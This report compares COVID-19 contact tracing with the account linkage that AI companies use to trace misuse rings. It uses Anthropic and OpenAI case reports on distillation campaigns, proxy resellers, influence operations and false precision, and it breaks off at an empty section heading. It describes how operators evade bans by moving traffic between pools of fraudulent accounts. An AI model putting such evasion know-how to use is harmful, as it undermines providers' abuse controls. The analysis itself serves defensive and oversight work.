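# Tracing outward from flagged accounts on AI services: what digital contact tracing teaches about false positives and privacy

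## What are contact tracing and account linkage?

Account linkage is the practice of inferring that the same person or group controls two or more accounts on an online service. AI companies use it when they catch someone misusing a model. Suppose a company flags an account for using a chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Closing that account achieves little if the same people control forty others. To find those accounts, investigators usually look for ones that share something with the flagged account, such as a payment card, a device, a network address, or a habit of sending near-identical requests at the same times of day.

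Public health workers have long asked a similar question about infected people. In contact tracing, they start from one patient and look for others whom that patient may have infected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone apps did part of this work, and researchers could compare the apps' alerts with the test results users later reported. AI companies publish few error rates for their tracing, so the pandemic record is some of the best public evidence on what happens when an institution follows links outward from one known case.

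### Tracing people

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) defines contact tracing as systematically identifying, assessing, managing and supporting people exposed to an infectious person. In the manual form, a health worker interviews the index case, the infected person from whom the trace starts, by phone or at home, and asks whom they saw, and where, during the days when they could have passed the infection on. The health worker then notifies those contacts, tells them what symptoms to look for, and may check on them until the danger has passed. Who counts as a contact depends on the disease. The Democratic Republic of Congo's 2018 Ebola guidelines covered anyone who had touched or cared for a patient, or handled the patient's clothes or sheets, in the previous 21 days. British measles guidelines count a face-to-face meeting of any length, or more than 15 minutes in a small room.

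A broad definition of a contact finds nearly everyone who caught the disease, but it also means monitoring many people who did not. Narrowing the definition reduces that unnecessary monitoring but misses some infected people. Neither approach is right in general, and sometimes tracing is not worth doing at all. WHO (2026) advises against it for influenza, except for the first cases of a new strain, because flu spreads too quickly for tracers to keep up. Although contact tracing has a long history, the evidence for how best to do it is limited. WHO rates the certainty of the evidence behind each of its three general recommendations as very low.

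Digital contact tracing relies on a log instead of the patient's memory. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.0* describes the system they announced in April 2020. Each phone broadcasts a string of random numbers over Bluetooth, changing it every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the strings it receives from nearby phones. When a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the strings from that user's phone are added to a list. Other phones download the list at least once a day and check it for matches with their own logs.

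A match on its own does not set off an alert, since two phones may have passed each other in a corridor. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, explain how the National Health Service (NHS) app in England and Wales decided. It cut each encounter into windows of at most 30 minutes and gave every window a score:

risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

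The app gave full weight to contact within one metre, and beyond that the weight fell with the square of the distance. Infectiousness was zero, standard, or two and a half times standard, depending on how close the meeting was to the day the index case's symptoms began. On the scale that Ferretti and colleagues use, 15 minutes at two metres from a person of standard infectiousness scores 1. The app sent an alert if any half-hour window scored above 1.11, so a contact at that distance got an alert after 17 minutes but not after 15. Someone who sat three metres away for five hours got no alert, because no half-hour scored more than 0.89.

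That last result comes from a design choice that an earlier version of the NHS app made differently. *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020) describes a score that added up every encounter with every person who had reported symptoms, so several weak exposures could count as much as one strong one. An investigator who finds three weak links between two accounts also has to choose whether to add them up.

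### Tracing accounts

Account linkage goes through similar stages, but the company already has the records on its servers, so nobody has to install an app or answer a tracer's questions.

The trace starts from a seed account, the flagged account that corresponds to the index case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which outlines how the company investigates misuse of its Claude models, lists automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources as possible sources of seed accounts.

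Next, the investigator looks for traits that the seed shares with other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case in which, according to the company, three rival developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The shared traits included payment methods, network addresses, traffic that rose and fell at the same times, and request metadata (the technical details sent with each request).

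The shared traits form a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each account, device and address is a point, and a line joins an account to each device or address it has used. Two accounts that share a device are neighbours, and moving from one to the other is one hop. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes such a system for an online service that paid users bonuses for inviting others. One of its graphs held 93,237 accounts and 19,833 handset serial numbers. The software looked for connected components, groups in which a chain of lines joins every member to every other, and flagged all the accounts in any group whose statistics looked abnormal.

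That method needs no seed, because it searches the whole service for odd-looking groups. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) describes something closer to a trace. The researchers persuaded 23 people who sold fake reviews on Google's app store to reveal 1,356 accounts they controlled. A model trained on those accounts then found 1,308 more that seemed to belong to the same workers, which the paper calls "guilt-by-association" accounts. This nearly doubled the number of accounts, but the evidence for the additional ones is weaker, because the model inferred who controlled them from how they behaved, whereas the workers had named the first 1,356 themselves.

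Finally, the company must decide whether to leave each linked account alone, watch it, ask its owner for proof of identity, suspend it or ban it. A linked account is one that the trace reaches because it shares some trait with another account, which does not imply guilt. Anthropic says that it bans the accounts involved in the activity, but its outline doesn't specify how strong a link must be before an account counts as involved. The NHS app, by contrast, used a published formula and threshold.

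Linkage differs from attribution, which means working out who is behind an account. An investigator may be sure that one group runs fifty accounts without knowing who they are. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies a third problem, which it calls agent attribution. Someone has seen an AI agent (a program that acts online by itself) do harm and wants to know which account was paying for the model that drives it. Solving this problem can supply a seed account, but it does not show which other accounts are linked to it.

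### Kinds of account

The significance of a link between two accounts depends on what kind of accounts they are. A consumer account usually belongs to one person, who signs up with an email address or phone number and uses the model through a website or app. If two consumer accounts share a payment card, the most likely explanation may be that they belong to a couple or a family. A company workspace has many users on one bill, and they may also share an office network. A trace that treats their shared card as suspicious could implicate everyone at the firm because of one employee.

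Developers mostly reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Their software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters. A key may serve a single hobbyist or an app with a hundred thousand users, and a harmful request sent through the app may come from someone the key's owner doesn't know. Other customers buy access to the same model through a cloud company, which rents out computing power. The cloud company usually handles sign-up and billing, so the AI company may not have the card details or addresses that a trace would start from.

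Proxy resellers are businesses that route many customers' requests to an AI service through accounts they control. Anthropic describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying of Claude's answers with requests from unrelated customers. This complicates linkage. A trace can correctly link all these accounts to one business, but the people using them may have nothing to do with each other. Anthropic adds that the access routes fraudsters most often exploit are educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes, and it has tightened verification for all of them.

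### Four measures of a trace

Four statistical terms describe how well a trace has worked, and an example with invented numbers illustrates all four. A service has a million accounts besides the seed. Forty of them belong to the seed's misuse ring, a set of accounts used together, under common direction, to break the service's rules. The investigator follows one shared trait, say a network address, and reaches 100 accounts. Thirty are in the ring, and the other 70 belong to people who happen to use the same network.

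Precision is the share of accounts the trace picks out that belong to the ring, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. In contact tracing, epidemiologists call the same fraction the secondary attack rate, the share of traced contacts who turn out to be infected. Recall is the share of the ring that the trace finds, here 30 out of 40, or 75%.

The base rate is how common ring membership is before anyone considers a link, which in this example is 40 in a million, or one account in 25,000. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the link occurs among ring members than among unrelated accounts. The shared address appeared on 75% of the ring's accounts and on 70 of the 999,960 unrelated ones, or 0.007%. Dividing 75% by 0.007% gives a likelihood ratio of about 10,700.

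A link that is ten thousand times commoner among the guilty sounds like proof. But the investigator has to combine it with the base rate, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the link = odds before the link × likelihood ratio

The odds before the link were 1 to 24,999. Multiplying them by 10,700 gives odds of about 3 to 7, which is the same 30% probability as before. Most of the accounts reached are innocent because there were so many innocent accounts to begin with.

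The investigator can improve precision by requiring a second trait. Suppose 24 of the 30 ring accounts also show the seed's unusual pattern of requests, and so do 7 of the 70 unrelated ones. Keeping only the accounts with both traits leaves 31, of which 24 belong to the ring. This narrower definition of a contact raises precision to 77% but lowers recall from 75% to 60%, because it excludes six ring accounts that the broader definition included.

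In the example, somebody knows which accounts are in the ring. Real investigators seldom do, and this can badly distort the measures. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) reports on card fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. Judged by incomplete police labels, the method had a precision of only 17%. When the researchers checked flagged but unlabelled users by hand, their estimate rose to at least 87%. Both researchers work at Grab and were evaluating their own company's system, but even a much less generous check would show that 17% was far too low. The method relied on signs that a user had disguised a device. It caught every known fraudster who showed these signs, but only 55.9% of known fraudsters did, which limited its recall.

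### Putting the two side by side

Searches of preprint archives and the web found no published work that directly compares contact tracing with account linkage, so this report draws on the separate literature on each, along with a few related papers. Security researchers have borrowed from epidemiology before. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) models an intruder moving between computers inside a network as an infection. That model describes how an attack spreads, whereas an investigator tracing a ring is looking for accounts that one person may have controlled from the start. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) discusses contact chaining, in which a government follows phone records outward from a suspect to find the other members of a criminal group. Contact chaining is much closer in aim to account linkage, but it does not involve disease.

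*Digital Contact Tracing Using IP Colocation* (Malloy, Cahn and Koller, 2020) is the closest link between the two fields, though it applies linkage to contact tracing rather than the reverse. It proposed tracing COVID-19 contacts with a tool from online advertising, a graph that joins devices seen on the same internet address at about the same time. Each shared sighting adds 1/N to the weight of the link, where N is the number of devices on that address. Two phones alone on a home router gain 1/2, while two phones among 200 in a hotel gain 1/200. The method ignores the busiest addresses. Malloy and colleagues warned that this would produce more false positives than Bluetooth or satellite positioning, but suggested that the graph's scale, over a billion devices and other identifiers, arguably made up for it. Scale can help a trace find more true contacts, but it doesn't help a person whom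 the trace reaches by mistake.

The main terms pair off as follows.

| Contact tracing | Account linkage |
|---|---|
| Index case | Seed account |
| Contact | Linked account |
| Time spent near the index case | Shared card, device, address or behaviour |
| Risk score and alert threshold | Strength of the link and the standard for acting on it |
| Positive test | Finding that the account belongs to the ring |
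| Quarantine | Suspension |

Each row of the table is a hypothesis that could be wrong even if the others hold. The first two look fairly safe, since they only name where a trace starts and what it reaches. The row on tests is weaker, because no laboratory test can show that an account belongs to a ring. Quarantine and suspension may differ most. Under the early NHS design that Briers and colleagues describe, an alert meant 14 days of extra restrictions. If the person who had triggered it then tested negative, the app would recalculate each contact's score and release anyone who now fell below the threshold. Suspended accounts are released this way only if the company has built a similar process.

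## How do AI companies trace a misuse ring?

Outsiders learn how AI companies link accounts mostly from case reports, which the companies publish after closing the accounts. Anthropic describes its own procedure in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Its investigators read the flagged activity to understand what the user was doing and how, and they work out who is behind it "where the evidence allows". After the bans, they use what they learned to improve the company's filters and policies, and sometimes share their findings with governments, other companies or the public.

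The outline has no separate step for linking one account to another. Linking must happen somewhere between investigating and banning, and outsiders would most like to see this step because it determines who loses an account.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a trace that began with a single request. In May, a classifier (a program that sorts requests into those Claude may answer and those it may not) blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned every account it associated with the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told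 other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Anthropic's largest published traces concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The three rival developers that Anthropic accused in February 2026 were the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each made up of one request and Claude's answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

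Many of the requests looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. Investigators saw the pattern when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Linking the accounts therefore largely established the case, rather than extending a known one.

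The evidence linking the accounts to one another was different from the evidence linking them to a company. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software spreads work over many accounts to make it faster and more reliable. This is good evidence that one party controlled the accounts, but a proxy reseller's software could produce the same pattern as easily as DeepSeek's own.

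Investigators traced the accounts to DeepSeek through request metadata, which led them to particular researchers at the company. With Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. With MiniMax, investigators combined metadata with clues from the infrastructure behind the requests, and compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

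The match to individual staff is probably the most persuasive of these, since it's hard to think of an innocent explanation. But Anthropic doesn't say what the metadata contained, so a reader can't judge how close the match was. The timing is weaker evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. This suggests someone was coordinating the accounts, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model the day it comes out, so the timing does little to identify MiniMax. Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in all three attributions without defining the phrase.

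The three companies reached Claude through proxy resellers. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters", because when it bans one account another takes its place. The network of more than 20,000 accounts mentioned earlier was one of these. Anthropic doesn't say whose distillation requests that network carried, or how many of its accounts are among the 24,000. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so nearly all of the 24,000 must have served DeepSeek or MiniMax, and a single reseller may well have supplied most of them. If so, the 24,000 figure reflects the size of that reseller's stock more than the size of any one company's operation.

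### What happens after a ban

By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. They were the three from February plus Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave a count of exchanges for five of the seven, and some count of accounts for four of those five.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period of the exchange count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
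| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one pool; size of a second pool not stated | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two companies operated differently. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so tracing the accounts that held those conversations would end at the vendors' sources. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious ties to MiniMax.

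Traffic per account varied widely across the cases in the table. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through its 5,380 accounts, or about five or six requests per account per day. Zhipu used its 273 accounts for a data-processing system that handled 770,609 exchanges in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. A simple cap on volume might have caught Zhipu but would have missed Moonshot, unless Moonshot's accounts were also busy with other customers' requests. Investigators therefore needed to find out what the accounts had in common.

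The Alibaba case is the largest, and it shows most clearly what happens after a ban. Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 accounts to send nearly 3 million exchanges a day, roughly 850 per account. Anthropic doesn't say whether the peak came before or after the ban, so it's hard to tell from outside whether the ban achieved much.

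If investigators had known about both pools, they could have closed them on the same day. That is why Anthropic, according to the same report, tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning the accounts individually. It can then act against everything the organisation uses, but the copying continues while investigators build the case.

The policy also assumes that an account belongs to one organisation at a time, which Anthropic's own findings make doubtful. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. People working for a proxy service had created the accounts, paid for them and directed them together, and Alibaba was one of the service's customers. An investigator who started from an Alibaba request and followed shared payment details might collect all the reseller's accounts, including some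 that had never handled anything for Alibaba. Banning them all might still be right, since Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, but it would be wrong to report the total as Alibaba's accounts.

Something like this may explain a discrepancy in Anthropic's own figures. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, the company put Alibaba's campaign at almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The exchange counts can both be right. Subtracting 28.8 million from the 151 million that Anthropic later counted for May to July leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is below the reported peak. The account counts are harder to reconcile. Perhaps the second pool held the other 20,000, or perhaps Anthropic changed its mind about which accounts were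 Alibaba's, which would make the June figure a large overcount. The September report doesn't include enough information to tell.

Another case from September shows how easily an investigator could mistake a reseller for a single user. Anthropic found an account that had drafted a grant application for poxvirus research. The account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers had produced the application in about an hour. The account's operator had logged in through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned account farm also used, so an investigator who saw only the application and the shared proxies might have concluded that the farm's owners were interested in poxviruses.

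Sometimes the owner of the account is a victim. Resellers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals, and in one extortion case the intruders took an AI key from an organisation they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A trace that started from those attacks would lead to the organisation whose key was stolen. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity instead of banning the account immediately, and it bans the accounts that fail.

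### Clusters that leave a public trail

OpenAI's cases from 2026, by contrast, mostly concern scams and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and OpenAI often describes the accounts only as "a cluster" or "a small set". Its published evidence relies far more on content than on payment cards or devices. This may be partly because a propagandist has to post ChatGPT's answers, which lets OpenAI compare the posts with what ChatGPT wrote, whereas a company copying a model keeps the answers to itself.

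OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users very likely worked from places as far apart as Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. But a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT, the article appeared online under a journalist's name the next day, and the operation then posted Facebook comments citing it. The user in Pakistan also asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions someone had sent, including a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account. A shared address would probably have added little to this evidence.

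Content can also be weak evidence. The users of another set of accounts drafted emails in English, mostly in the name of one Hong Kong consulting firm. They wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland and were mostly active during mainland business hours. The firm's name is a fairly specific link between the accounts, but the characters and hours fit hundreds of millions of people, so they only help investigators guess where the operators were. Occasionally a user reveals the scheme directly, as when a member of a Cambodian romance-scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

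Some of OpenAI's investigations end with a single account. The company began investigating an account that wrote about African politics after a lead from Meta, Facebook's owner, which had its own evidence about the pages where some of the material appeared. OpenAI also banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of other platforms. Counting accounts on an AI service can therefore badly understate the size of the operation behind them. When a reseller runs the accounts, the count can also overstate one customer's part.

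Anthropic also uses outside evidence. It connected one banned user to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, partly because the user's conduct was consistent with public reporting on the group. In July 2026, Microsoft had described one of the methods involved, which exploited hotel wi-fi. Anthropic also mentions that Google published a tracker of hostile distillation earlier in the year.

### The "Tech and Tariffs" case

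In June 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether two operations were one. It had banned a cluster of accounts, likely based in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and its page on the case, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), describe the links in some detail.

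Investigators first matched the comments and cartoons to posts by X accounts that appeared to be fake. They then noticed that these accounts interacted with another group on X, which had been spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Accounts in that group repeatedly reposted the "Tech and Tariffs" material. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it looked fake, were created in late 2025, and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of the same network.

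One of the X accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had circulated earlier among accounts from "Nine-emdash Line", an operation OpenAI exposed in October 2025. OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", though it thought the images strengthened the impression of a wider network.

OpenAI was right to treat the two links differently. The groups on X had interacted repeatedly, and the accounts had a similar age and appearance. The link to the older operation rested on one account and some images, and anybody can copy an image from a public post. Even the stronger link deserves some caution, because none of the accounts spreading the data claims appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had only their public behaviour to go on. OpenAI was also the target of the campaign it was assessing. X appears to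 have suspended the accounts independently, which modestly supports the view that they were fake, but not that one group ran them all.

Anthropic seems more willing than OpenAI to join clusters together. In September it described several groups of extortionists as part of one operation by suspected affiliates of a collective called ShinyHunters. It acknowledged that the groups appeared disparate and seemed to use their own tools and working methods, but considered their approaches and objectives similar enough to link them. Criminals who steal data for ransom tend to have the same objectives, so on the published evidence this looks like a looser standard than the one OpenAI applied to the Marcos images. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't publish.

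OpenAI is also cautious about people whose connection to a case is unclear. In August it traced some AI-generated posts to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from other people's work. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI says in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it can't determine how they relate to the operators in Russia.

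OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, concerns another false think tank, this time in Latin America. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, the banned users had generated reports that discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire, so OpenAI concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the organisation rather than just working for it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the local staff did not know this and did their research in good faith. If one of them had opened a ChatGPT account for work, it would have been under the same direction as the rest of the ring, and a trace could have correctly reached it even though its owner had done nothing wrong.

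### Replies and omissions

The accused companies have said little in public about the account evidence. Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Anthropic's June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had no answer from Alibaba either. It quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry, but neither point rules out that the accounts were Alibaba's.

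The Chinese government has denied the accusations more directly. In July it rejected American claims that Moonshot had used Anthropic's technology, saying China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September its Commerce Ministry said US officials' accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Both denials are general. To rebut the linkage itself, a company would need to see which accounts Anthropic attributes to it and why, and the public reports don't give that detail.

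The same gap affects anyone else who wants to check the work. Anthropic names the kinds of signal it uses but doesn't say how much weight it gives each one. OpenAI explains more of its reasoning about content but usually leaves out the number of accounts. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a fraudster who knew the exact signals could avoid them. It's harder to justify leaving out how many accounts investigators examined and cleared, or how many they banned and later restored. Those numbers would tell a fraudster very little, and without them nobody outside the company can estimate the precision of a trace.

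## How often were contact-tracing apps right?

Researchers estimated the precision of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales at about 6%, the share of people alerted in its first three months who went on to report a positive test. It isn't clear how much of this low figure was due to the app, because an alert could go wrong in several ways.

A contact-tracing app could misjudge a distance and alert someone who had sat at the far end of a tram. It could also alert someone who had been close to an infected person but hadn't caught the virus, or fail to alert a contact who had caught it. The first two errors lower a trace's precision, and the third lowers its recall. Better radio measurement would help only with the misjudged distances. Even with perfect measurements, an app would alert many healthy people, because most people who spend 15 minutes near an infected person don't catch the virus.

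### Misjudged distances

A phone estimates distance by how much a Bluetooth signal has weakened on its way from another phone. But bodies also absorb the signal, metal walls reflect it, and the angle at which someone holds the phone affects its strength.

*Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (Leith and Farrell, 2020) reports a test on a Dublin tram. Seven volunteers with identical phones sat in set positions for three 15-minute sessions, swapping seats between sessions. This gave readings for 108 pairs of positions, about half of them less than two metres apart. The readings had little to do with distance. When the researchers moved one phone along the aisle, the signal was weaker at three metres than at four. Putting different people in the same seats often shifted the reading by about 10 decibels, more than the difference between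 1.5 metres and 4 metres in the aisle.

They then applied the alert rules of three national apps to the readings. The Swiss rule would have sent no alerts. According to the paper's summary, neither would the German rule, but the detailed results give it an alert rate of 9%, both for pairs within two metres and for pairs further apart. The Italian rule would have sent alerts for about half the pairs in each group. An alert under that rule therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and carried no information about who had been close to whom on this tram. The rule accepted almost any signal the phones could pick up, and cutting the required time from 15 minutes to 10 raised both rates to 80%.

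Detection was similarly poor on a bus. Leith and Farrell (2021), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, took readings from 60 pairs of positions, all within two metres of each other for at least 15 minutes, and the Swiss rule missed every pair.

These tests were small and used Android phones in vehicles full of metal, and the NHS app estimated distance in its own way. According to a government blog post, *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge global...* (2020), an update that October began using the time between successive signals to smooth out echoes. The update also ended a simpler kind of false alarm, in which Apple and Google's software showed users a "possible exposure" message even when the NHS app then scored the encounter as too minor for an alert.

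*Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* covers a study that checked Australia's COVIDSafe app against the work of human tracers in New South Wales between May and November 2020. The app found only 15% of the close contacts, and only 39% of the people it flagged were close contacts. This 39% isn't comparable to the NHS app's 6%, because it counts everyone the app flagged who had been near the index case, whether or not they caught the virus.

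The best evidence that the NHS app's risk scores tracked actual infection risk comes from Ferretti and colleagues, who compared the scores of 7 million alerted contacts with the positive tests those contacts later reported. For each half-hour window, the chance that a contact caught the virus and reported it rose almost exactly in proportion to the risk score, by about 0.3 percentage points per point.

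This is consistent with the tram results, because errors that make the reading for one pair of phones unreliable can still leave a clear trend across millions of pairs. The length of an encounter also mattered more than the app's estimate of the risk per minute, and phones can measure time much better than distance. The tram tests fixed the time at 15 minutes, so they tested the app's distance measurements.

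### Contacts who never caught the virus

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, studied the app from its launch on 24 September 2020 to the end of that year. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. It sent about 1.7 million alerts, or 4.2 for each infected user who agreed to have their contacts alerted. The researchers estimated that 6.0% of the people alerted later showed symptoms and tested positive, a figure known as the secondary attack rate. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from roughly 5% to 7%.

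Two short sums show what this means in practice:

1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17 people alerted for each one who later tested positive

4.2 × 0.06 ≈ 0.25 cases found per index case

The app had to run about four traces to find one infected contact. Human tracers were about as precise as the app. Of the close contacts they reached in December 2020 and January 2021, 6.9% were infected. But they reached only 1.8 contacts per index case, so they found about 0.12 cases per trace, half as many as the app.

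In at least one case, a contact-tracing app was less precise than human tracers. *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* describes a testing programme for about 50,000 university students in Leuven between October 2021 and January 2022. Of the contacts the app alerted, 5.0% were infected, compared with 9.8% of the contacts who didn't use the app and were reached by human tracers.

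The NHS figure of 6% almost certainly underestimates the share of alerted people who had caught the virus. It counts only those who reported a positive test through the app during their quarantine or in the two weeks after it. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, explain why many infected people never did. Until spring 2021, contacts without symptoms couldn't get a free PCR test (the standard laboratory test), and the app didn't advise people to book a test after an exposure alert until a version released on 27 April 2021. Britain's statistics office, which tested a random sample of households, estimated that there were 1.5 to 3 times as many infections as reported cases in the app's first year.

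If the same ratio held among alerted users, between 9% and 18% of them had caught the virus. This range is rough because people who know they have been exposed may be more likely than others to get tested. If so, the app missed fewer infections among them than the national ratio suggests. Even at 18%, more than four in five alerted users were uninfected.

Some of the alerted users who were infected would have caught the virus even without the encounter that set off the alert, so it helps to compare alerted users with those who had received no recent alert. Kendall and colleagues did this for every day of the app's first year. In May 2021, the odds of reporting a positive test were 77 times higher for recently alerted users than for the rest. At the lowest point of the year, they were 2.4 times higher. The researchers attribute most of the drop after May to the spread of the virus, because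 when it is widespread, users without an alert are also at considerable risk.

The app alerted 7 million contacts between April 2021 and February 2022, and they reported about 240,000 positive tests. The yield was only 3.4%, perhaps because many more people were vaccinated by then. But it varied widely by type of contact. Half of all contacts lasted about 40 minutes or less, while half of those that led to an infection lasted six hours or more. Ferretti and colleagues counted anyone exposed for at least eight hours in a day as a household contact. These people accounted for 6% of contacts and 41% of infections. People who met the index case on several days, but did not seem to live with them, accounted for another 14% of contacts and 24% of infections.

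A stricter rule would therefore have been much more precise. The researchers estimate that tracing only contacts of an hour or more would have kept over 80% of the effect on the epidemic. Since the typical contact lasted 40 minutes, this would also have removed more than half of the alerts. They also found that adding up the risk from all the windows of an encounter predicted infection somewhat better than the app's rule, which used only the riskiest window.

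Even the better predictors had limited accuracy. A model that used only the length of the encounter and the local level of infection could rank a randomly chosen infected contact above a randomly chosen uninfected one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More elaborate models did hardly any better. The app had no information about ventilation, masks or whether the contact was immune, and nobody could have sorted the contacts much more accurately without that information.

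Yield is also an incomplete measure of the app's usefulness, because the alerts most likely to be right went to people who lived with the index case, and most of them presumably already knew they had been exposed. An alert to a stranger who had been at the same restaurant was much less likely to be right, but that person couldn't have learned of the exposure any other way.

### Infected contacts who received no alert

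For the app to record a meeting, both people had to be using it. If users had mixed at random with everyone else, 28% of 28%, or about 8%, of meetings would have been between two users. The index case then had to agree to share the result, which 72% did in the first three months, reducing the figure to under 6%. This estimate is rough because friends and colleagues probably tended to make the same choice about the app, which would raise it, while some users switched off Bluetooth tracing, which would lower it. Still, the app must have missed most infected contacts, however well it measured distance.

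The Leuven researchers could ask individual students what alerts they had received, so they directly measured the share of exposed contacts the app had alerted. It was only 4.3%, and conventional tracing found ten times as many cases. The app's alerts arrived an average of 1.2 days after the index case's test result, although speed was supposed to be its great advantage.

In England and Wales, the government also mistakenly left the app's alert threshold too high for five weeks. At the national launch in September 2020, the developers added the infectiousness of the index case to the risk score. This lowered the scores, so the threshold was meant to drop from 900 to 180 on the scale the app then used. It stayed at 900 until the update of 29 October set it at 120.

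Alerts per index case then rose by a factor of 2.9. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app's effect on the epidemic grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, whereas it would have barely changed if the additional alerts had mostly been useless. The higher figure is weak evidence that they were useful, because it comes from a model that assumes all alerts are about equally likely to be right. The lower figure comes from comparing case numbers between areas with higher and lower app use, so it doesn't depend on that assumption, though the estimate for the early weeks is very uncertain. It suggests that the old threshold had excluded people who were worth alerting.

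Missed alerts are easy to overlook because the people who should have received them usually never find out, whereas someone who stays home needlessly after a false alert knows about it and may complain.

### How many cases the alerts prevented

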